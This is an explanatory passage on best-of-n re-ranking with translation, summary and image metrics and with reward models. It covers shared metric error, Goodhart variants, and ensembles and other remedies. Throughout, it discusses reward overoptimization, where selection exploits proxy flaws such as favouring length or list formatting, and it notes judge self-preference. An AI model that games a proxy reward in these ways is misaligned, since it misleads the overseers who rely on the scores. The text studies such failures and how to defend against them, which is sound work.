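Each figure is the change in a score divided by the gain from selecting by that score directly. For example, selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered CLIPScore by 0.02, and selecting by CLIPScore raised it by 0.11, which gives −0.18. The first two pairs match almost exactly. The third pair doesn't match, but CLIPScore is published to only two decimals, so rounding alone could put its 0.27 anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.35.

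### When a held-out metric doubles the true gain

People want better quality, which no metric measures perfectly. Let Q be true quality, and suppose that

M = Q + S + E and H = Q + S + E′

S is an error common to both metrics, such as a bias toward a certain style. E and E′ are errors that each affect only one metric. All four parts are independent, with variances of 1 for Q, 1 for S and 2 for each of E and E′. The variance of M is then 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so σ_M is 2.

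| Quantity | Covariance with M | Change, best of 8 | Change, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target metric M | 4 | 2.85 | 5.19 |
| Held-out metric H | 2 | 1.42 | 2.59 |
| Quality Q | 1 | 0.71 | 1.30 |
| Shared error S | 1 | 0.71 | 1.30 |

With eight candidates, the target metric rises by four times the true gain in quality, and the held-out metric, H, rises by twice that gain. H overstates the gain because half of its rise comes from S, the error it shares with the target. Its private error, E′, adds nothing on average because it did not affect the selection. If H did not contain S, it would rise by 0.71, the same as quality, however large E′ was. A noisy held-out metric with unrelated errors is therefore a better check than a precise one that shares the target's errors.

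Now suppose that the shared error is larger and that better candidates tend to have less of it. Both metrics might favor smooth, confident wording in a pool where the smoothest candidates are often the least accurate. Let the variance of S be 4 and its covariance with Q be −1.2. Then

Var(M) = 1 + 4 + 2 − 2.4 = 4.6

Cov(M, H) = 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6

Cov(M, Q) = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2

The best of eight candidates now scores 3.05 higher on M and 1.73 higher on H, but its quality is 0.13 lower. With 128 candidates, M rises by 5.56 and H by 3.14, and quality falls by 0.24.

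A researcher with only the two metrics would struggle to tell these situations apart, because metrics can correlate either when both track quality or when they share errors. The correlation between M and H is 0.50 in the first situation, where quality improves, and 0.57 in the second, where it gets worse.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased score overestimates, on average, the quality of the output it selects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that amount.

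The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007) put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The chance of choosing the best option is 33% when the options are identical, 73% when they are one standard deviation apart, and 92% when they are two apart. Samples from one generator are often close in quality, so re-ranking them tends to fall at the unfavorable end of this range.

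Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the first worked example, Cov(M, Q)/Var(M) is 1/4, so a candidate that scores 2.85 above average probably has only 0.71 more quality. This corrects the estimate, but it doesn't change which candidate is chosen if every score shrinks by the same proportion.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this arithmetic on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the one that scored best on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then measured each winner's lead over the other versions on fresh questions. With 16 test questions, the lead on fresh questions was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the test questions, depending on the setting. The normal formula predicted this proportion with an average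 error of 0.064 across nine settings and several test sizes. It overestimated the proportion where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such results don't follow a bell curve.

Hu and Tang's model also includes an error shared by all the candidates in a round, which inflates the winner's score but can't affect which candidate wins. The same is true when a translation metric overrates every translation of a certain sentence. But the errors in their model come mostly from having few questions, so adding questions reduces them, while a metric's bias would remain.

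### The baseline's head start

The formula measures improvement over a random candidate, but many experiments compare the selected output with greedy decoding. If greedy output is already better than the average sample, selection has to make up the difference before it shows any gain:

gain over greedy = [Cov(M, Q)/σ_M] × e_n − (quality of greedy output − average quality of the pool)

In the first worked example, suppose that the greedy output is 1 point better in quality than the average candidate and that the metrics' errors on it are average. The best of eight then scores 1.85 higher than the greedy output on the target metric and 0.42 higher on the held-out metric, but its quality is 0.29 lower, though still higher than that of a random sample.

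Kovacs and colleagues found that, in some language pairs, scores on learned metrics rose but human raters preferred the greedy translations. This doesn't mean the metrics chose worse than chance within the pool, since they may have picked fairly good samples that still fell short of the greedy output. The greedy output's advantage over a typical sample also helps explain why selection looked more successful when Tan and colleagues compared it with a single random sample.

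BLEU probably favors greedy decoding more than human raters do, since greedy output tends to use the most common wording. Selecting by a learned metric can then lower BLEU relative to greedy decoding even if the two scores are unrelated within the pool.

### Agreement across systems and agreement within a pool

Researchers often validate a metric by comparing each system's average score with its average human rating. A high correlation between these averages doesn't imply a high correlation within a pool, partly because averaging removes most of the random error.

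Suppose a metric equals quality plus an independent error with variance 9. Quality is the sum of a general level for each system, which has variance 0.1 across systems, and a part specific to each output, which has variance 0.9. Among one system's outputs for a single input, the metric's correlation with quality is √(0.9/9.9), or 0.30. Across systems, with each system's scores averaged over 1,000 inputs, the correlation is 0.96. The metric therefore ranks systems almost perfectly, but using it to select among one system's outputs achieves only 30% of the gain that selecting by quality itself would.

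A metric also looks more reliable when it is tested on systems that vary widely in quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated Kendall's tau between metrics and human judgments of summarizers. For BERTScore, it was 0.77 across all pairs of systems in one dataset but only 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. For systems less than half a ROUGE-1 point apart, ROUGE's tau was 0.08 on one dataset and zero on another, though there were few such pairs, so these figures are uncertain. The results are relevant to selecting outputs because candidates in a pool are also often close in quality.

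Pooling outputs from many inputs can mislead in a similar way even without averaging. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores. If B_M and B_Q are these two shares, the overall correlation splits into

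r = √(B_M × B_Q) × r_between + √[(1 − B_M) × (1 − B_Q)] × r_within

With Landesberg's figures, the second term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, so only that much of the 0.47 reflects an ability to distinguish between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg also measured recovery, the improvement from using the judge as a percentage of the improvement from always choosing the answer with the best reference score. The selection formula implies that recovery should roughly equal the within-prompt correlation. Results for five judges on about 500 prompts fit this well:

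| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6 |

Every recovery figure is within six points of the prediction, even though the scores aren't normal and contain many ties. In the main experiment, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. The reference scores only approximate quality, and any errors they share with a judge would make that judge look better.

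When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although its ability to choose among the original four answers had not changed. A small trial used several samples from one generator, which is closer to ordinary re-ranking. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The trial had just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

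A metric can also rank systems badly but rank outputs for the same input well. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) compared metrics with human ratings of how much important content a summary covered. For 11 systems that build summaries from sentences in the article, the MoverScore metric had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings across systems. Among summaries of the same article, the average correlation was 0.74. A developer who rejected MoverScore for ranking these systems badly might have missed a useful way to select outputs. However, the summaries came from different systems, and the correlation could be lower among samples from one system.

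### Quality that rises and then falls

In the normal model, the change in quality is e_n multiplied by a constant, whose sign doesn't change as more candidates increase e_n. If selecting the best of two improves quality, selecting the best of 2,000 improves it more. The model therefore can't produce the curves Gao and colleagues found, in which quality peaked and then declined.

The formula for those curves is R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it shows where the normal model fails. For any pool from two candidates to 60,000, e_n is about 1.3 times d, so the first term, αd, is almost exactly the gain that jointly normal scores would give. The loss, βd², can occur only if the relation between the metric and quality changes among the highest scores.

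Heavy-tailed error is one possible reason that gains on a metric don't carry over. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score equal to quality plus an independent error, and examines the average quality of outputs that score above a very high threshold. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, this average rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average returns to that of unselected outputs.

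A small example shows why. Suppose that half of a generator's answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. To score s, a right answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong one needs an error of s. If p is the probability density of the error, then

chance that an answer with score s is right = p(s − 1)/[p(s − 1) + p(s)]

The table gives this chance for three kinds of error, all with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has a heavy tail.

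| Score | Normal error (%) | Laplace error (%) | Student's t error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 73 | 75 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 68 |
| 10 | >99.9 | 73 | 60 |
| 30 | >99.9 | 73 | 53 |

With normal error, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is excellent evidence that the answer is right. With the heavy-tailed error, errors of 29 and 30 are almost equally likely, so a score of 30 is only weak evidence. As the pool grows and the winning score climbs, accuracy first rises above the 50% expected from a random answer, then falls back towards it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, a 2024 paper on the same model, likewise finds that the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's.

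Gui and colleagues proved that the same three outcomes hold for any quality with an upper and lower limit, and checked them in simulations with up to 512 candidates. With normal error, quality kept rising. With heavy-tailed Student's t error (six degrees of freedom or fewer), it peaked and then declined at every strength of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

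Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad outputs, as in the analysis by Yano and colleagues. In simulations of this kind, Gui and colleagues found cases where selection ended up worse than a random choice. In one case with a decline, the metric still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Kwa and colleagues give a related example, in which a metric scores unusually good and unusually bad outputs perfectly but makes large, normally distributed errors on everything within one standard deviation of the average. The quality of the highest-scoring outputs should approach 1, the top of the range where the errors occur, because with normal errors the better outputs in that range are still more likely to get the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues state instead that quality returns to the average, 0. Their main point still holds, since quality levels off at 1 instead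 of rising without limit, even though the metric is unbiased at every level of quality.

It is unclear which of these causes explains the declines in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and found them roughly normally distributed. They therefore attribute the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments to a dependence between error and quality, though they allow that those reward models may have had heavier tails. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000. The scores also reflect both quality and error, so the shape of their distribution is only indirect evidence about the error.

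The effect also depends on how often the generator produces the outputs that the metric overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of best-of-n exactly for a generator with a small set of possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. With a proxy metric that overrates bad outputs the generator rarely produces, the true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as the pool grows. With another that overrates a common output, the true reward falls from the start.

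As best-of-n chooses from more candidates, true quality can rise, fall and then rise again. Suppose that the lowest-scoring half of outputs are bad, the next 40% good, the next 9.9% bad and the top 0.1% good. The chance of selecting a good output is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 99% with 5,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that rules this out, under which quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove a more limited result, consistent with the example, that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the curve of true quality against score rank. A developer who stops at the first decline may therefore miss a later recovery, though testing for one requires a much larger pool.

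### Goodhart's law in a fixed pool

In the usual statement of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Two of them need only selection, so they can occur in a fixed pool of outputs.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it makes the gain smaller than it looks without making quality fall. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches scores so high that the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. Quality can then fall in large pools, as in the heavy-tailed example.

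Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene and change how the measure and the goal are related. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, which raises their marks without improving what the marks were meant to measure. Re-ranking can't do this because it doesn't change the candidates, but it can produce a similar result. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned to score long answers highly because informative answers are often long. Selecting by it gives longer answers that may be no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look just like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

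Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that has its own aims and acts with the metric in mind. Re-ranking doesn't create such a party, but one may have influenced the pool of outputs beforehand. In the 2026 entry by Kanojia and colleagues, for instance, developers may have tuned some of the competing generators on the selection metrics, though not necessarily to influence anyone's selection.

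The worked example in which quality falls from the first choice doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The metric never tracked quality within that pool, so there was no relation to break down as selection got stronger. It may have tracked quality across whole systems, where researchers tested it. With three of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on programming tasks, any amount of selection also made results worse.

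### Metric error, shared error and real trade-offs

Error that belongs to the target metric alone makes selection less effective, but can't by itself make quality worse. This error also explains why the target score nearly always rises most. In the first worked example, halving the variance of E increases the gain in quality from 0.71 to 0.82. The held-out metric would then rise by 1.64, still twice the true gain, because reducing E doesn't change S.

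In Kovacs and colleagues' study, learned translation metrics rose together without a matching improvement in the human ratings. The most likely reason is that the metrics share errors. Bhatnagar's image experiment shows shared error more directly, because the judge that passed many wrong images was the same type of model as the selector. People can also make the same errors as a metric, for instance if they rate a fluent mistranslation without seeing the source.

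A real trade-off is different because both measures can be right. Suppose one metric measures an image's looks perfectly, another measures its match to the prompt perfectly, and the two qualities have a correlation of −0.2 within the pool of images. Choosing the best-looking of 96 images improves looks by 2.5 standard deviations and worsens the match by 0.5. A more accurate metric wouldn't prevent the loss. The results of Ma and colleagues look partly like this, since separate checks confirmed that the prettier images followed their prompts less closely. Summary B in the library example has the same problem because it is accurate but nearly empty.

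Scores alone often can't show why one metric improved and another didn't. When COMET rises and chrF falls, either metric may be wrong, or the translation may be more fluent and less accurate. Human ratings of the greedy and selected outputs show whether quality improved, and separate ratings for accuracy and fluency would show whether one improved at the expense of the other. Rating a few random candidates from the same pools would show how much of any disappointing result is due to the greedy output already being better than a typical candidate.

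## Choosing with several metrics or with weaker selection

A developer who distrusts a single metric can add others with different errors, select less aggressively, or look for a better metric. Combining metrics has the strongest evidence, because human raters have confirmed that it improves translations. The evidence for weaker selection comes from automatic scores and questions with checkable answers.

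### Averaging the ranks from several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues' raters saw no general benefit from selecting translations by one metric. They also judged translations selected by several metrics together. Because the metrics have different scales, the researchers combined them by rank averaging, as Ma and colleagues did for images. Each metric ranks the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the system keeps the sample with the lowest average rank.

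Here is an imaginary pool of four translations, with each translation's rank on each metric in brackets. Lower scores are better on the first metric, and higher scores are better on the other two.

| Translation | Predicted error | Similarity in meaning | Word overlap | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 (0) | 0.70 (3) | 48 (3) | 2.00 |
| Q | 0.5 (1) | 0.84 (1) | 55 (1) | 1.00 |
| R | 0.9 (2) | 0.86 (0) | 50 (2) | 1.33 |
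| S | 1.4 (3) | 0.75 (2) | 57 (0) | 1.67 |

Q wins although no metric ranks it first. P, which has the lowest predicted error, comes last.

Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. If one metric out of ten gives a disastrous mistranslation a very low score, that candidate only ranks last on that metric, and good ranks on the other nine can outweigh it. Kovacs and colleagues also tried keeping the candidate whose worst rank was the best, which makes a single bad rank count more heavily. With all the metrics combined, this rule did slightly worse than rank averaging on all 14 automatic measures.

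The table compares greedy decoding with three ways of selecting an output. The broad combination uses metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT and several word-overlap metrics.

| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
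| MetricX and its QE version | 0.700 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 50.4 | 18.2 |
| Broad combination | 1.09 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 57.4 | 25.7 |

Adding the QE version of MetricX to MetricX changed almost nothing. The broad combination produced only about half of the gain on MetricX, but it raised COMET22 and avoided most of the loss in BLEU.

Human raters gave the broad combination the best overall score of any method, significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001). Kovacs and colleagues report that it also came first in every language pair except English–Hindi. They had four combinations rated in all six language pairs, and picking the best of four slightly overstates its score, but the p-value is too small for this to explain the advantage over greedy decoding.

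XCOMET-XXL was not part of the broad combination, so it could serve as a held-out metric. It scored the combination slightly below selection by MetricX alone, but the human raters rated the combination higher.

For two language pairs, Kovacs and colleagues also break down the raters' MQM error points by type of text:

| Text | Greedy decoding | MetricX | Broad combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
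| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

The combination had fewer errors than greedy decoding in five of the seven rows and more in the two news rows. None of the seven differences is significant by itself. In the Chinese manuals, selection by MetricX had raised accuracy errors from 1.38 points to 2.19, and the combination lowered them to 0.96.

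For the message from the online shop, combining metrics avoided a false translation. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both favoured the version that said the item was out of stock, but COMET22 gave that version a lower score. The combination chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which is clumsy but accurate.

Kovacs and colleagues also tried two-stage versions to save computation. These used QE metrics to narrow the pool to 32 samples before MBR decoding with several metrics. One such version made fewer errors than the broad combination in English–German news, reviews and speech, so using less computation does not necessarily reduce quality.

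### What averaging can't remove

The earlier worked example, in which a metric's score is Q + S + E (quality, shared error and private error), explains both the success of the broad combination and the failure of the MetricX pair. If k metrics share S but have independent private errors, the variance of the error in their average is

Var(S) + Var(E)/k

Adding metrics shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged. With the variances used before, choosing the best of eight candidates raises quality by 0.71 with one metric and by 0.90 with four. An unlimited number of metrics would raise it by only 1.01, while choosing by quality itself would raise it by 1.42.

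Averaging metrics can even lower quality further. In the example where better candidates tended to have less of the shared error, choosing the best of eight by one metric lowered quality by 0.13, and choosing by the average of four such metrics lowered it by 0.16. Averaging reduces the random error, so the choice depends more on the shared error.

A good combination therefore needs metrics with different biases, and having many similar metrics is not enough. Word-overlap metrics might therefore help, even though they measure quality poorly by themselves. In the human ratings, leaving them out of the combination reduced errors in five of the seven types of text above, but gave a worse result across all six language pairs.

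### One re-ranker trained on five summary metrics

*SummaReranker* combines metrics during training. Its model takes the article and one candidate summary as input and predicts, for each metric, the probability that the candidate is the best in the pool. The system keeps the candidate with the highest total probability. Like the re-rankers of Pernes and colleagues, it needs reference summaries only during training, to compute the metrics.

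These are the results on CNN/DailyMail for summaries by PEGASUS. Each re-ranker chose from 30 candidates.

| Metrics used in training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BARTScore (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | 44.23 | 21.48 | 87.39 | −2.78 |
| Three ROUGE scores | 47.16 | 22.55 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
| BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 20.90 | 87.56 | −2.55 |
| All five | 46.59 | 22.41 | 87.77 | −2.58 |

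Training on all five metrics kept most of the gain on each and avoided the fall in ROUGE-2 that came with BERTScore and BARTScore. The five metrics are not independent, though. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L correlate at 0.98 on these summaries, while BARTScore correlates with each of the others at between 0.66 and 0.68.

The gains were much smaller on XSum. With 15 beam-search candidates, re-ranking raised ROUGE-1 from 47.33 to 48.12. With a more varied pool of 30 candidates, ROUGE-1 reached only 47.72, and ROUGE-2 fell from 24.75 to 24.16.

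Three graduate students compared the re-ranked summaries with PEGASUS's usual output for 50 articles from each of three datasets, and on average found the re-ranked ones more faithful. More copying probably doesn't explain this preference on CNN/DailyMail, because the re-ranker there favoured candidates with more new wording. But the students saw no summaries from a re-ranker trained on just one metric, so their ratings don't show that using several metrics helped.

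### Ensembles of reward models

For chatbot answers, researchers usually combine several reward models into an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They trained five small reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared three ways of combining their scores R_1 to R_k:

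mean = (1/k) Σ R_i

worst case = min R_i

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of the R_i

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 1. Four of them give another answer 0.5, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.2, so the mean selects it. But its worst-case score is 0.5, and its uncertainty-weighted score is 0.22 when λ is 0.5, so both cautious rules select the first answer.

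Coste and colleagues chose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They repeated the experiment with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. At the largest pool size, ensembles improved the gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. As the pool grew, the gold score did not decline under the cautious rules, but it did decline with noisy labels when answers were chosen by the ensemble's mean score.

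The 75% figure probably overstates what a developer would gain in practice, because it comes from comparing the methods at 12,500 candidates, where a single reward model may be well past its best pool size. If so, a developer could get some of the improvement just by generating fewer answers.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model could also share errors with the proxies. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors using real human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch on a large body of general text, each with a different random seed, and then trained five reward models from each on preferences. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

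The reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining as the one that selected an answer rated it more highly than those with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore share errors, which averaging their scores can't remove.

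On summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers measured how often the selected summary beat an unselected one, according to a larger reward model:

| Selector | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3 |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3 |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0 |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the selectors, so it could share their mistakes. A language-model judge that was not trained on that data also rated outputs selected by single reward models significantly lower than those selected by ensembles. For chatbot answers, its ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble.

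Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually worked about as well as the cautious rules. They also had to fix a problem with those rules. Preference training uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so a reward model can add any constant to all its rewards for a prompt without changing its training loss. If one model added 5, its reward would almost never be the minimum. The researchers therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. The mean doesn't need this correction for re-ranking, because a constant shifts every candidate's mean reward equally.

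Even the more varied ensembles kept some faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one to train a chatbot, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from a model trained with another ensemble doubled in length. These results come from reinforcement learning, which shifts a generator's outputs much further than choosing among 64 samples does, but they show that all five reward models in an ensemble can overvalue the same feature.

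Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less, because the reward models share most of one network and differ only in small added parts. Given the results on pretraining, these models are likely to share more errors than separately pretrained ones.

### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

Another remedy keeps the metric and weakens the selection. Soft best-of-n draws one candidate at random, with better chances for higher scores. If candidate i has score r_i, its probability is

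P(i) = exp(λ r_i) / Σ exp(λ r_j), summed over all candidates j

For three candidates with scores of 3, 2 and 1, a strength λ of 1 gives selection probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With λ at 0.1, the choice is close to random (37%, 33% and 30%), and with λ at 5, the top candidate's probability is above 99%.

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best strength from a sample of outputs that have both a target score and a true quality score. It first converts each target score into u, the share of outputs that it beats. If Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank, ordinary best-of-n reaches a peak or a trough where

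∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation for n. For soft best-of-n, it uses the ranks u as the scores and searches for the λ at which the covariance of u and Q(u) among the selected outputs is zero. At that λ, a slightly stronger preference for high scores would no longer improve quality.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the target score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal covered only the top 5% and there were about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A benefit at 50 candidates makes sense because a pool of that size has a 92% chance of containing at least one misjudged response.

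The next experiment used small reward models trained on a gold model's preferences, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold model's score for ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and stayed there. Tuning n in ordinary best-of-n also reached a peak, and a smaller pool takes less compute to generate. Soft selection is therefore most useful when the candidates already exist or the pool size is fixed for some other reason.

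HedgeTune needs true quality scores for its one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use, but any errors in those scores will affect the tuning. If only preference data are available, they suggest an ordinary search over settings. HedgeTune also assumes that quality has at most one turning point as the setting changes. Quality can have several, so a developer should compare it at each solution, and at the weakest and strongest settings, before choosing one.

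### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of answers unlike those the generator usually writes, on the theory that reward models make their worst mistakes on unusual answers. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here r is the reward, and T is a list of numbers that the reward model computes internally from prompt x and answer y. P is a small separate network trained on typical answers to predict T. A large prediction error suggests that the answer is unfamiliar, so the penalty is larger.

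The researchers needed only prompts and the generator's own answers to train P, without quality labels. Choosing a good λ is easier with some labelled answers, although a fairly wide range of values worked well in their tests.

They trained P on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and chose among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size and at a pool size of 512.

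| Selected by | GSM8K: best / 512 | MATH-500: best / 512 | BigBench-Hard: best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, adding the penalty didn't make the bad reward model useful. Using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most familiar answer, gave the best results there.

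Part of the gain may come from selecting answers in a familiar format rather than better-reasoned ones. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number on a marked line. In one case, a long, wrong answer without that line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve. Many of the answers that the reward model selected probably didn't give a result in the expected form.

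Surprisingly, larger versions of P in the experiments predicted T more accurately but were worse at selecting answers, apparently because they predicted unfamiliar answers well too.

### Comparing translations in pairs

If a metric can hardly distinguish the candidates, weakening its influence only brings the result closer to a random choice. For their 2026 WMT entry, Wu and colleagues replaced the usual metrics with a language-model judge that reads two translations side by side and picks the better one. Language-model judges often favour whichever text comes first or second, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. If S[i, j] is 1 when translation i wins in first position against j, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, the total is

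score(i) = Σ S[i, j] − Σ S[j, i], summed over the other candidates j

The translation with the highest total wins. Ramon Llull proposed a similar system for elections in the 13th century.

Wu and colleagues tested the judges on translations that people had rated for WMT in 2025. They drew eight translations at random for each of 198 English–Chinese and 200 English–Russian texts. The table shows Kendall's tau with the human ratings and how often each selector put the best translation first. A random selector would do so 12.5% of the time.

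| Selector | Chinese: tau | Chinese: best first (%) | Russian: tau | Russian: best first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.224 | 20.2 | 0.306 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4, in pairs | 0.208 | 19.7 | 0.308 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in pairs | 0.167 | 21.7 | 0.224 | 29.5 |
| MetricX-24 (largest version) | 0.023 | 18.2 | 0.064 | 17.5 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.016 | 15.2 | 0.022 | 11.0 |

The standard metrics picked the best translation about as often as chance would, or slightly more often. The judges had much higher rank correlations than the metrics in both languages. In Russian, Gemini 3.5 Flash also picked the best translation for 72 texts, compared with 35 for MetricX. In Chinese, the counts were 40 and 36, so its advantage at picking the best translation is much less certain.

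The test doesn't separate the effect of comparing translations in pairs from that of using a stronger model, because none of the judges also scored translations one at a time. The eight candidates also came from different systems, up to 18 in all. In the actual entry, each generator wrote a translation and then revised it seven times. Successive revisions by one model are likely to be closer in quality, so they may be harder to rank.

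Pairwise judging also requires many calls to the judge, 56 for eight candidates, compared with eight evaluations by a QE metric. The entry used two generators, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues reduced the number of calls per text from 240 to 142 by choosing a winner from each set of eight before comparing across the sets.

The final judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had also written half of the candidates, so self-preference could have affected the choice. Selecting outputs with any judge also optimizes for that judge's scores, so those scores, and scores from similar language models, are weak evidence that selection improved the translations.
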